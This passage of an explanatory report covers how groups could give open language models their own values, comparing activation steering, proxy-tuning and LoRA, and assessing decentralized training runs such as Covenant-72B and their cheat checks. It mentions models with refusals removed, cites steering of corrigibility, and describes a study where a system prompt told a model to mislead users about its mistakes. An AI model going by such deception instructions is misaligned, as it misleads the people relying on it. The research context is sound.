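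A more specific ban, in the EU's revised AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems used to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and targets the kind of image tool that AI Forensics tested. No European or American law seems to forbid a site from hosting a text model just because someone removed its refusals. People can still break the law by how they use such a model, and a host that knows of a crime may have to respond.

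### Why the largest models are more exposed

Large models are easier to cut off because few people can run them at home. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 20 large processors.

Running a customized version of K3 is harder than sharing it. A LoRA that added 0.3 per cent to the model's parameters would take up about 17 gigabytes, and the society could put it on its own website. But its members could use the file only through a company that already ran K3 and was willing to load somebody else's LoRA.

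Such a company would have little to gain by defending the society, whose members would bring in only about $7,800 a year at Tinker's prices. One newspaper story about a chatbot that condemns divorce could cost the company more than that in staff time and worried customers. The company could also drop the model because too few people used it. Thinking Machines has already retired 19 models at once, so the society should expect to lose a service more often for commercial reasons than because of its doctrine.

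A paid service also has more points of failure, because the society can lose access if any one company in the chain refuses, whereas it keeps a file as long as one copy survives. Suppose the host, its cloud supplier and its card processor each have a 5 per cent chance of refusing service in a given year. If the chances are independent, the society has a 14 per cent chance of losing access in one year and a 37 per cent chance over three years.

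It could then move to another host, if one existed. It could also rent the processors itself from a company that has less reason to check what its customers run. Keeping K3 available around the clock would cost more than $500,000 a year. Opening the chatbot for two hours every evening would cost about $44,000 a year, plus the cost of the time spent loading the model. Those limited hours might suit a society with regular study meetings, but not a priest who needs an answer in the middle of the night.

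The society could protect its smaller model much more cheaply by posting the file on two sites run by different companies and keeping copies on several members' disks. It could also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that anyone who downloads a copy can confirm that nobody has altered it.

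## Steering a model as it runs instead of retraining it

The Catholic society may not need to train and distribute a large model of its own. Its members could leave the developer's weights unchanged and use activation steering, put the society's values in a system prompt (the model's standing instructions), or combine the model's output with that of a small model the society has trained.

### How to find a direction and add it

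Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer represents every fragment of text as 4,096 numbers, called activations. Steering adds the same list of numbers, v, to each fragment's activations at one layer.

1. The engineer writes pairs of texts that differ in one trait and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
2. The model reads both texts in each pair, and the engineer records the activations at a chosen layer.
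3. The engineer subtracts one set of activations from the other and averages over the n pairs, so v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻). Here h⁺ comes from the text that shows the trait and h⁻ from the text that lacks it.
4. While the model writes an answer, the software replaces h with h + αv at that layer. A larger α strengthens the trait, and a negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose the trait is formality, the layer has only three numbers and the engineer has written two pairs.

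| Pair | Formal text | Casual text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for advice | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 0, −2) |
| An apology for lateness | (5, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | (4, 2, −2) |
| Average, v | | | (3, 1, −2) |

If the model's activations are (2, 1, 4) halfway through an answer and α is 0.5, then h + αv is (3.5, 1.5, 3). The later layers work from the changed numbers, and the model becomes more likely to write "I regret" than "sorry".

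The middle number differs only in the second pair, perhaps because the formal apology mentioned a court. If so, this vector would also make the model slightly more likely to mention courts. With hundreds of pairs on varied subjects, such chance differences mostly cancel out.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate, to find a steering vector. Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues) averaged over many pairs and tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, or willingness to let people change the model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave corrigible answers a probability of 57 per cent by default, 79 with a suitable system prompt, 83 with steering and 93 with both. Finding a vector took less than five minutes on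 one processor. But the same method hardly changed the model's multiple-choice answers on sycophancy, and large values of α made the model's writing worse.

Poorly chosen examples can make a vector less effective. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew about 90 per cent of their examples from one group of topics. A vector based on averages then scored 46 per cent lower, while their own method, which filters out variation that other concepts share, scored only 12 per cent lower. The society would have this problem if it compared encyclicals with internet posts, because the vector would capture the style of papal prose as well as the moral teaching.

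A group would do better to have the model answer each question twice, once from within the tradition and once from outside it. Chen and colleagues automated a process like this in 2025 with persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), someone describes a trait in ordinary language, and the method extracts a direction from the description. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen's team found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which also predicted how narrow fine-tuning would shift a model's personality. A group that retrains its model could use persona vectors to check whether the training had also made it more sycophantic.

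### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

In the best-known comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), steering did worse than prompting and LoRA. It tested how well each method could make two Gemma 2 models bring 500 concepts into their answers. A model judge graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615, steering with a vector learned through training 0.543, and steering with the difference of means 0.239.

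Many of the concepts were narrow topics or types of word, and the researchers trained each LoRA on only 72 examples, so the ranking might not hold for moral outlooks. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also disputes part of the result. It found that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more specific features, came close to LoRA on the same benchmark when the features were chosen more carefully.

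Steering did better when Xenos and colleagues tested personality traits and emotions. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | No intervention | Short prompt | Difference of means | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* concepts (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Personality (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

The comparison favours steering somewhat, because the researchers tuned the vectors for each concept but used only a short instruction as the prompt. It still suggests that steering works better for traits that affect a whole answer, such as warmth, than for particular subject matter, and Catholic teaching involves both.

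### Steering values and politics

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, ran a test closer to what the society needs. They took 152 people's answers to a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for others. Then they asked Llama 3.1 8B for advice on dilemmas in which values conflict, and measured how well the values in its answers matched each person's priorities. A match of 1 in the table would mean the answers ranked the relevant values in the same order as the person did.

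| Method | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt describing all 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt describing the most relevant values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and relevant-values prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA and relevant-values prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Prompting with the relevant values worked about as well as LoRA, and combining the two worked best. A longer prompt is therefore not necessarily better. The society could have software pick out the principles relevant to each question, much as Magisterium AI looks up documents, instead of pasting a whole catechism into every conversation.

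These scores came from model judges, and human readers noticed a smaller change. On a six-point scale, they rated the values named in the prompt only 0.19 points higher than in ordinary answers. All the methods worked least well on power and achievement, and values such as independence were harder to strengthen than care for others. A libertarian institute might therefore find it harder than a charity to steer a model toward its values.

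Political steering can change a model's conclusions, but not reliably. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The simple difference of means ranked a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one correctly 71.5 per cent of the time, and a trained direction did so 94.5 per cent of the time. Tam then steered along the trained direction while the model completed sentences. Steering left produced the claim that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance, while steering right produced a description of the policy as "a nightmare for taxpayers".

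It attributed that phrase, along with a tax figure, to a real Republican congressman, but Tam could find no record of him saying it. Several other answers contained invented quotations. A society would be worse off with a chatbot that made up statements by popes than with one that was merely secular. In two of the five examples Tam tabulates, pushing the model to the right didn't produce a conservative answer. One answer still opposed repealing Obamacare, and the other defended enlarging the Supreme Court.

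Prompting is also less reliable for unusual combinations of views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas and found that Gemma 3 12B and 27B could cover most of the political compass. When the persona was both left-wing and authoritarian, models followed the left-wing half much more reliably and often gave libertarian answers on social questions. Catholic teaching also crosses party lines, combining concern for the poor with conservative views on sexual ethics, so a model might replace it with a more common set of views. Richer persona descriptions helped larger models reach more extreme economic positions but didn't help those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, so a group that relies on prompting has a reason to use a bigger model.

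### Guiding a large model with a small one

Before a model picks its next word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In proxy-tuning, the society would train a small model on its doctrine, then use the effect of that training to adjust the large model's scores. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, give the formula

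p = softmax(s_large + s_tuned − s_untuned)

where s_tuned and s_untuned are the scores from the small model after and before training.

Suppose somebody asks whether a lie that spares a friend's feelings is acceptable, and the large model scores its two possible answers, "depends" at 3 and "wrong" at 2. This gives "depends" a probability of 73 per cent. Training changed the small model's score for "depends" from 2 to 1 and its score for "wrong" from 1 to 3. Adding the small model's changes to the large model's scores gives 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 for "depends" and 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 for "wrong", which raises the probability of "wrong" to 88 per cent.

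Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and its base version to guide the 70-billion-parameter base model. On average, this closed 88 per cent of the gap between that base model and Meta's own chat version. It did less well in arithmetic, where it raised the score from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for Meta's version. Running the two small models adds about a fifth to the large one's computation.

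The original method needs models that share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removed that restriction by combining the models' probabilities for single bytes, and used two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to guide Llama 3.1 8B. The society could in principle train one small model and use it to guide each new large model. But the experiments tested general skills rather than a moral tradition, and if the small model got a doctrine wrong, it would push the large one towards the same mistake.

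### Fluency and side effects

A small experiment with a harmless trait shows how steering can go too far. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to make a fictional texting partner sound more distant. They wrote eight pairs of guarded and eager replies, used them to find one influential activation in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and changed only that activation. On a five-point scale of distance, the replies' scores rose from about 1.1 to between 2.6 and 3.0.

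Steering lowered coherence from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. When asked for 9 times 6, the steered character sometimes replied "Who cares about math", whereas the unsteered model always answered correctly. Stronger steering made the replies vaguer rather than colder. The society's chatbot might similarly sound devout without answering the question.

Researchers often miss such effects because they usually check only whether a vector changes the behaviour it was made for, as *Steering Geometry* (2026) points out. An engineer who tried ten layers at five strengths, with 100 test questions for each combination, would have 5,000 answers to grade. At five minutes an answer, a theologian would need more than 400 hours to grade them all, so a model would have to do most of the grading.

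One remedy is to steer only when the model needs it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are about the size the society would use. They measured ρ, how far each activation already lay along the desired direction v̂ (v scaled to length 1). If ρ was below a threshold m, they raised it to a target s:

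h becomes h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and otherwise stays the same.

The system prompt instructed the model to mislead users about its mistakes or to dismiss people in distress. With 50 training scenarios for each trait, steering largely restored honesty and compassion. Selective steering preserved the model's general ability better than adding a fixed vector everywhere, and the model repeated itself much less in long conversations. This is encouraging for a society that wants its model's values to hold under pressure, although the developer had already trained this model to be honest and compassionate.

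### Long conversations and long reasoning

Steering can fade as a conversation grows, even though the software adds the vector again for each new word. Xenos and colleagues found that other steering methods drifted over 20 turns, while their filtered vector kept an 80 per cent joint score for trait and fluency and eventually matched a system prompt.

Steering has also had some success with reasoning models. *VERS* (2026) steered one away from expressing doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. This removed at least 99 per cent of the detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph. Unlike doubt, however, a moral outlook doesn't show in a few recognisable phrases. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to steer models into acknowledging hints that had influenced their answers. The effect depended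 heavily on the model, the set of questions and the kind of hint, and the steered models produced slightly more broken reasoning.

Steering may work less well if developers stop having models reason in words. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) examined reasoning that takes place in activations rather than text. Steering those hidden steps had little effect on what the model wrote afterwards. None of these studies steered a model towards a political or religious outlook during a long agent task, so a political party that wants an agent to draft its briefings has little evidence about whether steering would work.

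### Whether a few directions can hold a tradition

The best argument that steering vectors can give a model Catholic values is that the model was already trained on a great deal of theology. A vector doesn't have to contain the doctrine if it can make the model draw on what it learned about how a Catholic moralist thinks. In the same way, one instruction to write as a lawyer changes many things about an answer at once.

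But a fixed αv pushes every answer in the same direction, even when a tradition has different rules for similar cases. The Church forbids euthanasia but allows a dying patient to refuse burdensome treatment. A vector for "respect for life" might push the model towards condemning both. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that using more than two vectors tended to weaken each one and risked making the answers less coherent, so adding one for each principle doesn't solve the problem. Tam's results also suggest that even party allegiance takes up more than one dimension.

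Steering is therefore more promising as a supplement to prompting. The society could put the relevant doctrine in the prompt and use a steering vector to make the model state it plainly and stand by it when a user objects. Results from Poole and Jahanbakhsh's combined method support this approach, though the method also scored lowest for reasoning.

### What each method depends on

The costs in the table are for the society's 300 members, who ask ten questions a week each.

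| Method | Access | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to write instructions | Choosing and testing the principles | 5,000 extra tokens per answer, or $780 a year at $1 per million |
| Activation steering | The weights, or a host that exposes activations | Writing pairs; choosing a layer and strength | Minutes of computing, then many hours of testing |
| Guidance by a small model | The large model's output scores and a small model's weights | Training the small model | Training the small model, then running three models at once |
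| LoRA | The weights, or a training service | Preparing data, training and testing | About $72,000 in the earlier estimate, mostly wages |

Steering helps most when retraining a model is difficult or blocked. It doesn't need the extra memory that training does, and a lock on fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily stop it. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B takes up only about 8 kilobytes, so the society could email it to its members. They would still need access to the model itself. For a model as large as Kimi K3, that probably means finding a host willing to apply the vector, since users can't apply it themselves through a service that returns only text.

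Unlike steering, guidance by a small model could also work on a closed model if the provider reveals the model's output scores, though the provider can stop revealing them. Liu, Han and colleagues used this method to improve GPT-3.5's accuracy about recent events when OpenAI revealed scores for only the five most likely words at each step.

Prompting doesn't require access to a model's weights. On Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt raised the match with people's values from 0.064 to 0.354, nearly as high as on the open Llama model. With prompting, the society could use the best closed model on the day it came out.

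But the society would depend heavily on the provider, which decides what instructions its model will follow and can replace the model without asking, so a prompt that works now may work badly a few months later. The society can at least keep its principles, test questions and approved answers in its own files, so it can try them on another company's model the same day.

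## Training models jointly over the internet

Every method described so far, even a system prompt, starts from a model that a developer chose to train and share. Joint training over the internet wouldn't need one, so it could still give the Catholic society a model if developers stopped publishing strong weights. According to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has called joint training a "political technology" because it could let people outside the big companies take part in AI development.

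### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary pretraining, many processors train the same model, each on different text. After every step, they combine their adjustments so that they all continue from the same weights. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they do this several times a second. In a data centre, special cables connect the processors. Pluralis Research, a company that develops joint training, estimates in *Decentralized Training Looms* that an internet connection carries 100 to 1,000 times less data than these cables.

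Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long ordinary training would take over home internet connections. For a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each update would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so it would take some 5,000 years.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the number of exchanges.

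1. Every group of processors starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the text for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference.
4. Everyone applies the average difference, and the next round begins.

The new weights are θ − α · (1/R) Σ (θ − θ_r), where θ is the old weights, θ_r is the weights group r ended up with, R is the number of groups and α sets the size of the change. Suppose one weight starts at 5.0 and three groups move it to 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0. The differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.2, so with α at 1 the new value is 4.8. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes into the current one.

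Douillard and colleagues used eight groups and matched the results of ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. Later methods also compress the differences. The table shows how much data one group would send during 30 training steps on a model with 72 billion parameters, at four bytes per parameter before compression.

| Method | Times it sends data | Size each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
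| Ordinary training | 30 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB |
| 30 local steps, then the full difference | 1 | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| 30 local steps, then a compressed difference | 1 | 2 GB | 2 GB |

The compression in the last row sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The group keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's difference.

The savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group to eight was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as one data centre to get the same result. Each group also has to hold the whole model, so home computers can't be used for large models. Pluralis avoids this by giving each machine only part of the model. In June 2026 it trained an 8-billion-parameter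 model across thousands of processors, some of them in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of joint training.

### The runs so far

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what seems to be the largest joint training run completed and documented so far. Their company, Covenant AI, trained the model on its network, Templar. They tested it alongside two earlier joint models and several trained in data centres. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25.

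| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Who contributed processors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved groups at a time | 32.7 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved groups | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 groups in all, up to 20 at a time; no approval needed | 67.1 |
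| Llama 2 7B (Meta, 2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | One company | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One company | 65.6 |

INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo worked on a model of useful size, but the model was weak. Epoch AI estimated that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and has less than a sixth as many parameters.

Nous trained Consilience on Psyche, a network on which it had already tested a 15-billion-parameter model in December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Consilience's score is no better than guessing, but Nous stopped training it far short of the planned 20 trillion tokens.

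Covenant-72B is much better. Its groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their processors were rarely idle. It roughly matched Llama 2 70B after training on little more than half as much text. But Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so Covenant-72B is about 32 months behind on this comparison. The best open models of 2026 trail the closed ones by a few months. Covenant-72B's chat version followed instructions better than Llama 2's, but it scored 63.9 on school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0 for K2-Chat, a slightly smaller model trained in a data centre.

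In a press release, 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, disputes the record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 the company was only beginning to retrain the model publicly, and it promised to publish the weights and benchmarks. Until it does, outsiders can't compare the two models.

Covenant's "volunteers" each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which would cost $576 a day even at three dollars an hour each. On average 24.4 groups were working at any time, but the network used the updates of only 16.9, so nearly a third of the work was wasted. Based on the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues give, the whole run took very roughly 380,000 processor-hours, or $1.1 million at the same price. Hundreds of groups like the society could raise that together, but the resulting model would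 be only about as good as one they can already download for free.

### How far behind joint training is

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest joint training runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest runs of any kind. Templar, then the biggest active network, was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But joint training had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates held, joint training would still be about eight times smaller at the end of 2029 and would catch up around the middle of 2031.

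I doubt that the faster rate has held. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations to train. Covenant-72B, which finished around sixteen months later, took about 4.8 × 10²³ (six operations for each parameter and token), or eight times as many. That is growth of a little under fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence, but the twentyfold figure is measured from 2020, when the projects were so small that rapid growth was easy.

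The largest data centres hold less than 2 per cent of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI thinks many of the rest may be idle for long periods. It is less clear how many of these their owners would lend. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulated proteins. A network running at its peak speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is 40 times as many as training Covenant-72B took and about as many as the largest Chinese training runs to date. A network as large as Bitcoin's, with some $30 billion of equipment, could do about 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI concludes that joint training won't catch up with the frontier this decade, though it could produce useful open models.

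A small team can also borrow one big computer, which avoids the problem of slow links. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on processors donated by the foundation of Jensen and Lori Huang. Pretraining on 18 trillion tokens was due to end on 1 December and would take about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that the project has ten full-time staff and documents its data and design in public. Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026) describes pretraining a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in Europe. Both routes look faster than joint training, but each depends on a donor or a government that could decline to support the next model.

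### Cheats and tokens

Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B, and the network paid contributors in cryptocurrency, so they had a reason to cheat. For example, a contributor could copy someone else's update and claim the reward. A program called Gauntlet tests a sample of the updates in each round by measuring how well the model predicts some text before and after applying them. If an update helps more with random text than with the text its sender was supposed to train on, the sender gets a negative score. Gauntlet also scales down unusually large updates so that no contributor can dominate the average.

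These checks are better suited to catching lazy contributors than biased ones. An update that made the model slightly more likely to praise a government might leave it predicting ordinary web text just as well as an honest update would. Psyche has groups repeat some of each other's work and compares the results, but these differ a little even when contributors are honest. In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research says that practical verification is "still an open problem" and that lax checks would allow "subtle and consistent influence by attackers". Approving contributors in advance, as INTELLECT-1 did, reduces the danger but also reduces the number of processors available for training.

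Paying for training in cryptocurrency can make its funding unreliable. Templar ran on Bittensor, a network with its own currency, TAO. In December 2025, the number of new TAO issued each day fell from 7,200 to 3,600, as scheduled. BTC-ECHO also reports that only projects attracting more investment than they lose now receive new TAO. A training run can therefore lose its income because investors have left, even if the training is going well, and participants can withdraw their processors just as quickly. Covenant's team had to extend its training schedule partway through because too few groups were taking part.

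After the model came out, Covenant AI left Bittensor. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network of "decentralisation theatre" and said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves held far more control than the public knew. Nobody had independently confirmed the accusations at the time, but Bittensor's token, TAO, lost about 18 per cent of its value. Nobody disputes that a single foundation controls the process that records transactions on Bittensor's blockchain, as CVJ.ch's *Bittensor und TAO* explains. Work on the network has continued without Covenant. At a conference in September, a team announced that it had trained an 8-billion-parameter model on gaming processors for $6,500, according to a press release, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).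 Whether that is cheap depends on how much text the model was trained on and how good it is.

### Who decides the values

Nous advertises Psyche as a way to make models "that aren't controlled by any single entity". Many people supply the processors, but Nous chose the training data for Consilience. It wanted a base model representing "the entirety of the creative output of humanity", though it left some less common languages out of the data. Nous also decided when to stop training the model. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, it announced that the network would move on to testing mixtures of data and to post-training the model behind Hermes 4.3. That model came from ByteDance, a large developer.

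Covenant AI likewise chose the text for its model, and did the SFT itself after the joint run ended. A society that lent processors to either network would have had no more say over the model's values than someone who only downloaded the model.

Still, a core team can choose different values from a large developer's, and a base model leaves most of the choices to others. Almost all of Covenant-72B's pretraining used one public collection of web text. A short final phase added more polished material, about 27 per cent of it instructions. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints under the Apache licence, so a group that distrusts assistant text could start from one made before the final phase. Web text has its own slant, though, as the work on OLMo showed. Those earlier checkpoints can also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for the 5,000 tokens of church documents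 in the society's prompts.

Groups that wanted more control could organise a training run themselves. A few dozen Catholic universities might do this, and so might groups with different values. For example, a Marxist party and a libertarian institute could share the cost of one base model and then each add their own values. They would have to agree on the pretraining text, but that should be easier than agreeing on values.

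### Sharing only the reinforcement learning

RL suits slow connections better than pretraining does. Most of the computation goes into generating trial answers, which each computer can do without contacting the others. It sends back a few pages of text and occasionally downloads newer weights. The answers can come from a version of the model that is two to five steps out of date, so the computers don't have to wait for the latest weights.

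Prime Intellect post-trained Alibaba's QwQ-32B this way to make INTELLECT-2, using answers generated by more than 800 machines. The machines that generated answers did about four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was trained on a single cluster. Nous Research has also used Psyche for supervised fine-tuning, training Hermes 4.3 on 24 groups of processors. Nous reports that this version beat one trained in the ordinary way, though it was testing its own product.

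The society's members could help with the RL from home. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model fits on a good home graphics card, and a LoRA that adds 0.3 per cent more parameters takes up about 160 megabytes, which a home connection can download in under a minute. The engineer could score each answer centrally, so cheating would be easier to catch than in pretraining. But computing was only about $15,000 of the $72,000 estimate for that model, and sharing the RL would not reduce the wages. The saving would matter more on Kimi K3, but each helper would need about 20 large processors.

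Shared RL is the more practical use of the technology today for a group that already has a suitable model, but it does not replace weights that developers stop publishing.

### Whether rules would reach a joint run

Governments can regulate frontier training partly because it happens in a few huge data centres that are easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that training over the internet could make this regulation less effective, and Epoch AI expects such training to limit the reach of rules based on large data centres.

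Today's projects aren't that hard to find, however, because Nous, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI are companies with named staff. Covenant's contributors exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and Psyche uses Hugging Face for some of its checkpoints. A court could order any of these companies to stop. Psyche's contributors can also fetch the weights from one another, so its network would be harder to shut down than Covenant's.

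A release threshold would be harder to apply to a jointly trained model. DeepSeek can test a finished model and withhold its weights, but in a run like Covenant-72B every contributor holds a full copy during training. By the time the organisers found a dangerous ability, dozens of strangers would already have the model, and any of them could post it. The organisers would have to test during training and stop early, or use a method like Pluralis's, in which no machine needs the whole model.

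Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the computing at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the computing used in joint training runs grows fivefold a year, a run would reach that threshold in early 2028. If it grows twentyfold a year, a run would reach it in spring 2027. The organisers would then have much the same legal duties as a large company, but far fewer lawyers to help meet them.
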